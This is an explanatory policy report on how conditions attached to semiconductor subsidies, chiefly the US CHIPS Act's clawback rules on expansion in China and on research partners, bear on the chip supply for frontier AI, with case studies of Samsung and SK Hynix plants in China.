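# Conditions on semiconductor subsidies as a lever on frontier AI development

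## How chip subsidies and their conditions bear on AI

A semiconductor subsidy is money that a government gives a company to build, expand or equip a chip plant. Many subsidies come with conditions, and a company that breaks them can lose the money. The best-known condition is in the CHIPS Act, the US law of August 2022 that funds chip plants and research through grants, loans and a tax credit. Companies that take its grants may not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years.

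Subsidy conditions matter to AI because the most capable models, called frontier models, need enormous amounts of processing capacity, or compute, to train and run. Very few companies make the necessary chips, and most of those companies have accepted public money. A government might therefore use the conditions on its subsidies to influence who can build frontier AI, where, and perhaps how safely.

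### From a chip design to an AI model

Nvidia, like the other large US designers of AI chips (AMD, Google and Amazon), owns no plant that could make its chips. It designs the B300, a processor for AI data centres, in California and sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which etches it into silicon wafers using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. The industry calls the most advanced processor chips, such as the B300, leading-edge logic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced wafer production. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives.

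The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's older H200. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all HBM outside China. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to market research reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026).

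Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this too, using a process it calls CoWoS. The process places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle install the finished processors in data centres. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models there, often on rented capacity. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, but still depends on TSMC and the memory makers.

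Some of these steps have been scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four US designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic, since phones, computers and networking equipment use the same kind of wafer. A designer that ran short of logic wafers could outbid a phone maker for them, but one that ran short of HBM had to wait for manufacturers to add capacity. The estimates rest on revenue figures and on assumptions about prices and manufacturing yields, but errors in these would have to be very large to close the gap between 12% and 90%.

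The shortage has also shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, and the memory shortage to the months that followed. HBM is likely to stay short through 2027. By the end of 2025, it made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on chip components. Epoch AI expects the supply of leading-edge logic to tighten next, as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes that phones also use.

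### Why governments pay, and in what form

The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, while Taiwan and South Korea gained many of the new plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), members of Congress worried about losing ground to China, the domestic supply of chips for weapons, and import disruptions like those the pandemic had caused. AI was not yet the main concern when Congress passed the CHIPS Act, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

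Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, describes a shift in the newest CHIPS Act funding from chip plants in general towards memory, packaging and optical links for AI computing. The main evidence is preliminary agreements from July 2026 with seven companies, worth up to $874 million in total. That is small beside the $39 billion that Congress set aside for plants in 2022, and none of the seven awards was final when the Commerce Department announced them.

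The government's leverage over a company after awarding a subsidy depends on the subsidy's form. With a grant, the Commerce Department signs a funding agreement that sets out the award and its conditions, then pays in instalments as the company proves that it has reached agreed milestones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the programme for Congress, and its report *Semiconductors* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of date in these agreements. Missing an "anticipated completion date" carries no penalty. A company that misses a "due date" forfeits the instalment attached to that milestone. If it misses the "clawback date" for the whole project, the government can demand back what it has already paid. By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of its direct funding. The unpaid remainder gave it stronger leverage, because withholding money is much easier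 than recovering it.

A loan gives the government the ordinary rights of a lender, and a loan guarantee commits it to cover a private lender's losses. A tax credit involves much less negotiation. A company that meets the terms of the statute claims back a share of its costs through its tax return, and for US chip plants that share is now 35%.

The newest form is equity, in which the government receives shares. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's grant into part of a 9.9% stake in the company, and it has since asked other companies for shares. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS Act awards. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* describes a minority stake in each of the seven firms "as a condition for receiving the funds". In April, NIST (2026) also issued terms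 for research money that let the department ask for royalties, patent licences, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later.

Five awards matter most for AI chips. The grant figures below come from NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, except for Micron's grant and Intel's exact total, which come from the Congressional Research Service's tally of Commerce Department data. The loan figures also come from that tally. All figures are upper limits.

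| Company | Grant | Loan | What the award supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.865 billion (since exchanged for shares) | none | Leading-edge logic in Arizona and Ohio, research in Oregon, advanced packaging in New Mexico |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | about $5 billion | Three leading-edge logic plants in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.44 billion | none | Leading-edge memory in New York and Idaho, among other projects |
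| Samsung | $4.745 billion | none | Leading-edge logic and research in Taylor, Texas; expansion of an older plant in Austin |
| SK Hynix | $458 million | $500 million | HBM packaging and research in Indiana |

About 59% of the award money the department had committed by January 2025 went to leading-edge logic and about 20% to leading-edge memory. The smallest award in the table went to the world's leading HBM company, although the department's award programme, CHIPS for America, announced it as support for chips "crucial to the AI supply chain". Judged only by what AI developers lacked in 2025, the money was poorly allocated. The allocation may look better if logic becomes the bottleneck, and AI was never the programme's only purpose.

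### What counts as a condition

Governments have long attached terms to industrial subsidies. In the 1960s South Korea and Taiwan gave cheap loans and tax breaks to firms that met export targets, and economists have often credited those terms with part of the two countries' success.

Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, define conditionality narrowly. They count only requirements that go beyond what the government is paying for and that the company would normally regard as a cost, such as higher wages or cleaner production. On this view, TSMC's Arizona plants are what the subsidy buys, and a promise to limit its operations in China is a condition. But under funding agreements a company can also lose its funding for missing a construction milestone, so a looser definition, which counts any duty whose breach puts the money at risk, suits chip subsidies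 better.

The two economists, who work at University College London and Harvard, classify conditions by four criteria. The first is the behaviour a condition targets, which can be fair access to the product, a socially useful direction for the firm's work, profit-sharing or reinvestment. The others are whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, how the two sides share risks and rewards, and who measures compliance and against what. Their cases include German loans for energy-efficient buildings and the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine. Rules about China fit awkwardly into their list of behaviours. A later guide, *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, puts such rules in a separate category, geopolitical conditions, and warns that they can alienate allies or split supply chains.

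For chip subsidies it is simplest to sort conditions by what they govern:

- **Location.** Under the CHIPS Act's Expansion Clawback, a recipient repays its award if it materially expands chipmaking in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) within ten years.
- **Partners.** Under the Technology Clawback, a recipient repays its award if it does certain joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern. That means a person or company with ties to one of those countries through ownership, control or jurisdiction, or one that appears on certain US lists.
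- **Profits.** Recipients may not spend the award on dividends or share buybacks, and those with large projects must pay the government part of any returns far above forecast.
- **Output.** US milestones include minimum production levels. Japan and the European Union have rules about whom a subsidised plant must supply in a shortage.
- **Behaviour.** These terms cover how the company conducts itself, for instance in training workers. A requirement about AI safety would probably belong here.

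Some of these duties are much firmer than others. Congress wrote the rules on location and partners into the statute, although Mazzucato and Rodrik noted in 2023 that the act was vague about the consequences of a failed audit, except in matters involving China. Terms that exist only in a contract are easier to change. GAO found that the Commerce Department amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. It changed the workforce terms for nine of them, including by removing requirements to provide childcare for employees. A later administration could just as quietly negotiate away a safety duty added to a funding agreement.

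### Conditions and export controls

Governments also limit the spread of AI chips through export controls, which are easy to confuse with subsidy conditions because both aim largely at China. An export control is a legal restriction on sending certain goods or technology abroad. A company that wants to ship controlled goods, such as US chipmaking tools for a foreign plant, needs an export licence from the government. Export controls bind everyone within their legal reach, while subsidy conditions bind only those who accept the subsidy.

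Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI. New US export controls then all but closed the Chinese market, and no memory maker could have kept those customers by returning a grant. With a clawback, by contrast, a company can calculate the cost of breaking a subsidy's conditions in advance, because it is roughly the size of the award.

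Conditions have some advantages over export controls, which can do little more than block or license transfers. A condition can require a company to build a plant, open its financial records to inspection or train its staff, including at sites in the United States where nothing crosses a border. Because the company has agreed to it, a condition can also limit a foreign company's investment in China even if the plant would need no controlled American tools.

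### How a condition could reach an AI developer

A condition on a chip subsidy can affect frontier AI only if it changes what a chipmaker does, the chipmaker's choice changes the supply of AI chips, and the new supply changes what AI developers can do.

Mazzucato and Rodrik use the term "additionality" for whether a condition makes a firm do something it would not otherwise have done, though their paper describes cases and does not try to measure this. Much depends on the size of the award relative to the company's other funding. Samsung's grant came to 12.8% of its planned Texas investment. TSMC and Micron have expanded their American plans so much that their awards now cover less than 4% of the cost, a level that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described to the Senate as "more appropriate". A smaller share is a better bargain for the taxpayer, but it means the company has less to lose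 if the award is withheld.

SK Hynix is the extreme case. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, reported quarterly revenue of about $75 billion at an operating margin of 80%. At that rate, its operating profit matches its $458 million grant in about seventeen hours. The grant looked larger when the company accepted it in December 2024, but its conditions last ten years. The threat of repayment alone would hardly worry SK Hynix now, though a company may still honour its terms to keep the tax credit or good relations with Washington.

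The CHIPS Act covers the supply of AI chips unusually well. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together make nearly all the logic, memory and packaging in the leading US-designed AI chips, and all four hold awards. If one of them limits its activity in China, no comparable rival outside the programme can replace it except Chinese chipmakers, to which US conditions do not apply. Timing is also a difficulty, because a condition on a new plant may take most of a decade to affect the number of chips, while AI developers plan their data centres a few years ahead at most. The last of the original project deadlines falls in 2033.

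*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the supply of chips can affect AI developers. Chips are physical objects made by only a few producers, so a government can detect large clusters of them, count them and keep them from particular users more easily than it can control data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. The paper also lists weaknesses in this approach: better algorithms get more from each chip, some dangerous models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

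Most chip subsidies try to move plants, which affects AI less directly. A processor made in Arizona does the same work as an identical one made in Taiwan, and TSMC can sell either to the same customer. The move makes American developers less exposed to a war or blockade around Taiwan. It gives them more compute only if it raises world output of a component they are short of. In 2025, an extra production line for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have helped them more than an extra logic plant.

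Subsidy conditions bind the company that signs the funding agreement, which is usually a chipmaker and not an AI developer. By July 2026, 24 companies had CHIPS Act awards for plants, materials or equipment, and Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. TSMC, for example, makes chips to other companies' designs and does not decide what models run on them. To reach a developer, a duty in TSMC's funding agreement would have to pass through its contracts with the designers and then through the designers' contracts with data centre owners, or be built into the chip itself.

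## The limits on chipmaking in rival countries in the US CHIPS Act

The Expansion Clawback covers building in countries of concern, and the Technology Clawback covers research and licensing partners. Both are based on a few paragraphs of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Semiconductor incentives*, that leave most of the key terms undefined. *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (15 CFR Part 231), a Department of Commerce regulation from September 2023, defines them.

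### What a recipient may not build

For ten years from the date of the award, the Expansion Clawback forbids any "significant transaction" that materially expands chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The Congressional Research Service dates the first final award to September 2024, so the earliest of these terms ends in September 2034. The US tax credit for chip plants carries a similar ten-year ban, which starts when the subsidised property enters service.

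Chipmaking here includes slicing and polishing wafers, building circuits on them and packaging the chips. It does not include making raw materials such as polysilicon or the tools that chip plants use. A toolmaker with an award could therefore open a tool factory in China without breaching the Expansion Clawback, as NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule confirms.

The ban also binds the recipient's affiliated group, a tax law term that generally covers companies linked by at least 80% of stock or voting power. Tax law normally excludes foreign corporations from such groups, but Congress included them here because a recipient could otherwise expand through a sister company in Shanghai. A joint venture in which the recipient holds 60% falls outside the group, but deals between the recipient and the venture remain subject to the ban. Commerce also reserved the right to treat the venture's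 actions as the recipient's own under general legal principles such as agency law.

An existing plant undergoes a material expansion if its capacity grows by more than 5% because the owner adds a cleanroom (a filtered, almost dust-free hall for chipmaking), a production line or other physical space. The 5% limit applies to the combined growth from all such additions over the ten years. Building a new plant is a material expansion whatever its size. The September text had mentioned only "an existing facility", so a company could have argued that the ban didn't cover new plants. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding; Revised Definition of "Material Expansion"* (2023) amended the definition in December 2023 to include them.

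How far an existing plant can expand depends on the capacity that Commerce writes into the recipient's agreement, which is normally based on past measurements. If the company is still equipping or expanding the plant when it signs, the department may record the planned capacity instead. For example, if a plant produces 80,000 wafers a month but will produce 100,000 once fully equipped, recording the planned figure would let it grow to 105,000 without a breach. With the current figure, added space or lines could take it only to 84,000.

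The agreement also sets how large a deal must be to count as "significant". The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Final Rule From Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* that the final rule left more of the limits to negotiation with each recipient. As a result, two companies with identical plants in China could end up with different limits.

The ban has two exceptions, and both apply only to legacy chips, the older types that the rules treat more leniently. One exempts existing plants that make legacy chips. Such a plant may grow by more than 5%, but if added space or lines raise its capacity by 10% or more, it stops counting as an existing plant and loses the exemption. (NIST's summary puts the allowance at 10%, but under the regulation's wording it ends just short of that.)

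The other exception is for expansions, including new plants, that produce legacy chips and "predominately" serve the market of a country of concern. Commerce requires that at least 85% of the plant's output, by value, end up in final products used in that market. For example, if a plant in China sells a controller chip to a Chinese factory that puts it in a washing machine for a German household, the chip counts towards the 15% that may go to other markets.

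The Commerce Department wanted the 85% test to keep subsidised companies from adding to a glut of cheap legacy chips on the world market. It thought such a glut could ruin American producers and leave the US military dependent on chips from China. One commenter supported the test but called 85% "a somewhat arbitrary level".

### Where legacy chips end and advanced chips begin

Congress itself set the limit for logic chips at the 28-nanometre generation. It told the Commerce Department to set equivalent limits for memory, packaging and other technologies, in consultation with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. For memory, Commerce chose limits that matched the export controls then in force.

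| Product | Legacy | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 28-nanometre generation or older, with planar transistors | Newer generations, and any chip with FinFET or gate-all-around transistors |
| DRAM (working memory) | Half-pitch above 18 nanometres | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND (flash storage) | Fewer than 128 layers | 128 layers or more, or an emerging memory technology |
| Packaging | No advanced three-dimensional integration | Direct attachment of dies or wafers, through-silicon vias, through-mold vias or similar methods |
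| Blank wafers | Silicon up to 200 millimetres across, compound materials up to 150 | Larger wafers |

In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel in the surface of the silicon. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin, so the gate can control it from three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a memory array, so a smaller number means denser memory. Through-silicon vias are vertical wires that pass through a chip to connect it with the chips above and below.

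AI hardware falls well within the advanced category. TSMC makes Nvidia's B300 on a process in its 5-nanometre family, with FinFET transistors. An HBM stack consists of DRAM chips made on processes finer than 18 nanometres and joined by through-silicon vias. A plant that packages a B300 with its memory handles components with those vias, so it would not count as a legacy packaging plant either. Both exceptions require legacy chips, so neither would allow a recipient to build a plant in China for AI processors or HBM, even if every chip stayed in the country.

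These definitions are based on manufacturing technology and do not mention AI, so they apply equally to processors in new phones and in data centres.

A separate list covers chips that are "critical to national security" and therefore never count as legacy chips, however old the process used to make them. It includes radiation-hardened chips, chips for quantum computers, compound semiconductors such as silicon carbide, and silicon photonics, which move data as light. Silicon photonics matter for AI because data centres increasingly use optical links between processors.

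The definitions leave one large gap. An expansion is material only if it adds space or a production line, so a recipient could in principle refit an old plant in China for advanced chips without breaching the Expansion Clawback. Commerce accepted such upgrades on condition that they comply with export controls. The controls on American and allied tools are therefore the main barrier to making leading-edge chips at existing plants in China, and the subsidy condition adds little to them.

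By 9 August 2024, and at least every two years after that, the Secretary of Commerce must issue a public notice of any further technologies that now count as legacy, considering the state of the art, including in countries of concern, and consistency with export controls. The second deadline fell in August 2026. Commerce appears to have added nothing so far. On 12 June 2026, the entry *Legacy semiconductor* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still had its September 2023 wording. A notice can add a technology without changing the regulation, but no such notice has come to light. Failing to issue one would not necessarily break the law, because the statute calls for a notice only "if applicable and necessary".

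These reviews can only widen the legacy category. If Commerce leaves the thresholds unchanged, the ban gradually becomes stricter in practice as ordinary products move to processes more advanced than the 28-nanometre limit.

### How the comments changed the draft

The Department of Commerce published the draft in March 2023 under the same title. The draft was stricter than the final rule in several ways. It drew 27 submissions, mostly from chipmakers, related companies and trade associations, but also from individuals, a law firm, a union and a foreign government.

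Under the draft, adding equipment, like adding space, could count as an expansion. Chipmakers objected that they constantly replace tools and tune their production lines to stay competitive, which often raises output a little. They suggested measuring expansion by new cleanroom space, since a company sizes a cleanroom for a certain range of production. Commerce agreed, reasoning that floor space, unlike output, does not fluctuate with the market and is easier for officials to check.

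The most valuable concession was probably that the final rule does not limit output gains from finer manufacturing processes. The Commerce Department measures a plant's capacity in wafers, but a finer process puts more memory or more transistors on each wafer. A memory maker that installs better tools in its existing buildings can therefore produce far more gigabytes a year without processing more wafers.

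Commerce made several smaller changes as well:

- It now measures capacity by the year, because a single month can be unusually busy or slow.
- The draft had set the threshold for a significant transaction at $100,000 over the life of the agreement, a trivial sum in an industry whose plants cost billions. The final rule leaves the figure to each agreement.
- The draft had covered affiliates from majority ownership upwards. The final rule returned to the statute's affiliated group, with its threshold of about 80%.
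- The draft had treated all three-dimensional packaging as advanced. Companies replied that they had stacked old chips with wire bonds for decades, and that such stacks lacked the bandwidth AI needs. Commerce then limited the category to newer methods.

The Commerce Department conceded much less on the numerical limits. Companies warned that the 5% threshold would in effect freeze their Chinese plants for ten years, and some wanted the 10% ceiling for legacy plants raised to 15% or 25%. Commerce changed neither limit. It also refused to extend the term "28-nanometre generation" to improved versions of that technology, because a company could then develop a new variant of an old process and use it to expand in China.

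Commerce also kept the 85% test, although several companies argued that "predominately" means more than half, or 70% at most. It pointed to the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, in which Congress had used 85% to define "predominantly". Chipmakers also complained that they often cannot tell where their products end up, since distributors resell them many times. They asked to count the place of first shipment, or at least to be protected if they had estimated in good faith. Commerce declined and told them to develop better tracking. A company that relies on this exception could therefore fail the test because of where its customers sell the chips.

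In *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US trade body for chipmakers, read the statute more generously. It argued that Congress mainly wanted to restrict new advanced capacity and transfers of know-how, and meant to let companies keep running their legacy plants. The text gave this reading some support, because the exception for existing legacy plants contains no percentage limit. Commerce answered that without a ceiling, a company could evade the ban by greatly enlarging an old plant instead of building a new one.

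A company would struggle to take that dispute to court because Congress exempted the Secretary's functions under the Expansion Clawback from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies' decisions. The company would have to find another ground, such as the terms of its own agreement.

### One plant, three changes

The table shows what happens if the owner of a plant in China makes one of three changes, first for a plant that makes advanced DRAM and then for one that makes legacy logic. Each plant starts 100,000 wafers a month, which Commerce would record as 1.2 million a year. The table assumes that each change is large enough to count as a significant transaction under the owner's agreement.

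| Change | Advanced DRAM plant | Legacy logic plant |
|---|---|---|
| (a) New tools in existing space, 8% more output | No breach | No breach |
| (b) New cleanroom, 6% more output | Breach | No breach |
| (c) New line for legacy chips, 12% more output | Breach, unless the whole plant passes the 85% test | Breach, unless the whole plant passes the 85% test |

**(a) New tools.** The plant now starts 108,000 wafers a month, but the owner has added no cleanroom, line or other space, so the growth is not a material expansion. Under the draft it would have been one. The wording of the regulation supports the owner's position, but parts of Commerce's explanation describe the 5% as the margin for ordinary upgrades, which suggests that growth from any cause counts towards it. The rule also does not define a "production line", so an owner that fitted many more tools into an existing hall might have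 to argue about whether it had added one.

**(b)** A new cleanroom adds 72,000 wafers a year, which exceeds the 5% allowance of 60,000. Splitting the project into two extensions of 3% each would not help, because Commerce adds them together. The DRAM plant has no exception available, so it is in breach. The legacy plant's capacity grows by less than 10%, so it keeps its exemption as an existing facility.

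**(c) A legacy line.** The new line adds 144,000 wafers a year, which takes either plant past both thresholds. The owner now needs the second exception, and it isn't enough that the new line makes legacy chips. The 85% test applies to the output of the whole plant, so the DRAM plant fails if it exports half of its memory, even if every legacy chip stays in China.

Suppose the legacy plant's existing lines produce $1 billion worth of chips a year and the new line adds $100 million. At most 15% of the total, or $165 million, may end up in products outside China. If the plant had been exporting $300 million, the owner would have to redirect a large part of its existing business to the Chinese market before adding the line. A smaller line would avoid the problem. A line that added 4% would not be a material expansion at either plant, and one that added 9% would still qualify for the legacy plant's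 exemption.

### Research and licensing with foreign entities of concern

The Technology Clawback applies only if the recipient acts knowingly and the joint research or licensing relates to a technology that Commerce has already identified as a national security concern. Knowledge includes being aware that something is very probably true, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask who its partner is.

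The list of sensitive technologies includes the chips that Commerce considers critical to national security and electronics that the US export control list restricts for reasons of national security or regional stability. The ban lasts for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than the ten years of the Expansion Clawback.

The limits rule out many partners as foreign entities of concern. A company counts as one if its principal place of business is in China or if it exists under Chinese law. A company elsewhere counts if the Chinese government and other Chinese holders together control 25% of its votes, board seats or equity, so two Chinese investors with 15% each would be enough. Individuals count only if they are citizens, nationals or residents of a country of concern and are located in one. In Commerce's examples, an Iranian working in Russia counts, but a Chinese engineer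 working lawfully in South Korea does not.

Organisations on certain US lists also count, including those on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Some commenters wanted Commerce to rely on such lists alone, because companies can check them easily. Another warned that China could set up small research firms faster than officials could list them. Commerce kept the broader definition and expects recipients to investigate their partners.

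Licensing means making trade secrets or know-how available to another party. The draft rule had included patents, and many companies protested that this would disrupt ordinary patent deals and lawsuits in China. Because a patent is a public document, Commerce exempted patent licensing in the final rule. It also exempted work on international technical standards, research within a corporate group, customer support, and the exchanges a company needs to have an outside firm package its chips.

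Commerce rejected several commenters' request for an exception for basic research and published information, because even if the starting material is public, the partners may develop it further and the foreign partner would share the benefit. It also refused to exempt joint work between toolmakers and suppliers of chemicals and materials, since that could help a country of concern learn to make advanced chips.

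Commerce intended the Technology Clawback to reach further than export controls. When one commenter proposed limiting it to technology subject to US export rules, the department replied that those rules do not necessarily cover recipients' operations abroad, and that a company receiving public money should not do research against US security interests anywhere. Some items on the clawback's list, such as certain compound semiconductors, do not need an export licence on security grounds. A licence from the export control office does not exempt a recipient from the clawback.

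The clawback may differ less from export controls than it first appears. When asked what it means for research to "relate to" a sensitive technology, Commerce said the phrase could reasonably be read to cover any work that would need an export licence or that involves a chip on the critical list. On this reading, export controls still determine much of what research is restricted, and the clawback mainly adds the critical list and a second penalty.

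The clause would almost certainly apply to a recipient that helped a Chinese memory maker develop HBM, which is used in AI chips. But neither clawback restricts who may buy AI chips. The clause would not stop a recipient from selling finished HBM or processors in China, because Commerce exempted the licences that come with the sale of a product. A chipmaker may even give a Chinese customer the technical information needed to design a chip, if the chipmaker will manufacture the chip itself.

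Work already under way in September 2023 may continue if the recipient lists it in its agreement. The listing requirement exists because a commenter feared that companies would rush into new partnerships and claim they were old ones. Commerce may still require a company to end a listed project as a condition of an award.

The statute's research ban applies only to the recipient, but Commerce's draft rule had extended it to the recipient's affiliates. Commenters argued that Congress had included affiliates in the Expansion Clawback and left them out of this one. Commerce dropped the extension but worried that a parent company could do the banned research itself and have a subsidiary sign for the award. It therefore adds conditions to the award agreements under the Secretary's general power to set their terms. If any company under common control with the recipient does research that the recipient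 could not, Commerce may recover up to the full award.

### Notification, review and repayment

A recipient must notify Commerce before any significant transaction that may materially expand chipmaking capacity in a country of concern, even if it is sure that an exception applies. Its chief executive or an officer of equal rank must certify the notification, which names the parties and their owners and gives the plant's current and planned capacity, chip types and manufacturing process. A company that relies on the 85% test must also document where people will use the final products.

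The Commerce Department then has 90 days to reach an initial decision, in consultation with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. If the decision goes against the company, the company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the department has another 60 days to answer. A company that loses must abandon the transaction and certify within 45 days that it has done so. The process can take about seven months, or longer if the department asks for more information or the government shuts down for lack of funding, since either event suspends the department's deadlines.

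Commerce can also open a review without a notification, for instance after a tip from a competitor, though it did not expect to do so often. In the final rule it estimated that the limits would affect fewer than ten companies and produce no more than ten notifications a year, at a cost to the government of about $110,000. Chip plants take years to build and need expensive equipment, and the trade press follows them closely, so Commerce thought it unlikely that anyone could expand one unnoticed. This reasoning is convincing for a new cleanroom but much less so for joint research, which may leave no trace outside the two companies, or for the 85% test, whose result even the manufacturer may not know.

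A recipient that goes ahead with a prohibited expansion must by default repay the full award. The Secretary can waive all or part of the repayment if the company signs a mitigation agreement, accepting measures to reduce the risk to national security. The U.S. Code provides for these agreements when a company is planning a transaction, and Commerce's regulation also allows them after the company has carried one out. The regulation doesn't specify which measures are sufficient, so the outcome depends heavily on who is Secretary and how much the government needs the company. NIST has ruled out exemptions and special licences, but a lenient mitigation agreement could have much the same effect.

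The Technology Clawback has no mitigation process like the one for expansions. Companies asked for one, but Commerce replied that the statute did not permit it. There is also no advance notification. Commerce opens a review, and the company normally has three business days to answer its questions. If Commerce initially finds a violation, the company again has 14 days to object, and Commerce makes a final decision within 45 days of the initial finding. If it confirms the violation, it must recover the full amount.

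| | Expansion Clawback | Technology Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | Required | None |
| Whose conduct counts | Recipient and affiliated group | Recipient; related companies through extra terms in the agreement |
| Chance to put things right | Company can abandon a planned transaction | None in the rule |
| Repayment after a final finding | Full amount, but the Secretary may waive it | Full amount, with no waiver; up to the full amount for related companies |

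The penalty is mandatory only after a final finding against the recipient itself, and the Secretary chooses whether to open a review. A Secretary might hesitate to demand $6.6 billion from TSMC over a single improper research contract, and might therefore prefer not to investigate closely. The extra terms for related companies allow a smaller penalty, which could make them easier to enforce than the statute's own clause.

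Once Commerce makes a final finding against a company, the award becomes a debt to the US government, and Commerce can refer the case to the Department of Justice if the company does not pay. Commerce can suspend further payments after the initial finding. Interest runs only from the final notice, so a company that received $1 billion in 2025 and lost a case in 2031 would owe $1 billion, with no interest for the six years in between. A company's agreement may contain harsher terms, and false statements to Commerce can bring criminal penalties.

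The public may learn little about whether companies comply with these limits. Congress made the records that companies submit confidential, except for use in legal proceedings and for information that a company agrees to release. When the Secretary finds a breach of the expansion ban, the department must notify the responsible congressional committees within 60 days, but it does not have to announce the finding to anyone else.

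## Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China and the enforcement of the limits

Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory in China, and both have accepted CHIPS Act awards. Their plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian are therefore the main practical test of the Expansion Clawback and the Technology Clawback. Because these plants also depend on US export licences, they show whether the subsidy conditions or the export controls have more effect.

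### The three plants

The plants in Xi'an and Dalian make NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers build NAND by stacking layers of memory cells, so a chip with more layers stores more data in the same area. The Wuxi plant makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and servers.

| Plant | Owner | Share of output | Upgrade reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
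| Xi'an | Samsung | About 40% of Samsung's NAND | From about 200 layers to 286 |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | All the NAND of its subsidiary Solidigm | From 192 layers to 240 or more |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | Around 40% of its DRAM, by older press estimates | Not covered |

The details for Xi'an and Dalian come from Reuters reporting, which 권 (2026) summarises in Korean in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*. SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel in 2020 for $9 billion and took it over shortly before the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China. The same deal produced Solidigm, a California-based company that sells drives for data centres.

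These plants matter less to AI than their size suggests. SK Hynix is expanding HBM production in Cheongju, South Korea, and will package HBM in Indiana. The Chinese plants supply storage and ordinary memory, which AI data centres also need in large quantities. In the first quarter of 2026, NAND storage accounted for 22% of SK Hynix's sales and DRAM, which includes HBM, for 77%.

Nobody has published a clean comparison of the two firms' yearly investment in China before and after their US awards. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share listing, gives company-wide capital spending of 8.3 trillion won in 2023, 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion (about $18 billion) in 2025. Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian account of the October reporting, describes the sums going into the Chinese plants as unknown. But Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China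 NAND upgrades* (2026) reported in August that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027.

The awards did not make either company wind down its Chinese plants, and they have not moved much of SK Hynix's investment to the United States. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* compares the Indiana project with the 1.1 quadrillion won (about $710 billion) that the company has announced for South Korea over eight years, and puts the American share at barely 0.5%.

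### From standing permission to yearly licences

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring licences for American tools going to advanced chip plants in China. It gave SK Hynix a year's exemption. In October 2023 it named SK Hynix a "validated end-user", which let the company bring approved equipment into its Chinese plants indefinitely, subject to some restrictions. Samsung had a similar authorisation.

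On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would revoke SK Hynix's status at the end of the year. The Commerce Department called the authorisations for foreign chipmakers a "Biden-era loophole". It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but did not intend to license expansion or upgrades.

Each company now submits a yearly plan of the American equipment it needs. In December 2025, BIS granted SK Hynix a licence for 2026, with quantity limits. In early November 2026, the company was still negotiating its 2027 licence, which covers only upkeep of the Dalian plant, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. The yearly cycle gives the department regular leverage. SK Hynix warned investors in its prospectus that a late licence could materially harm its Chinese operations.

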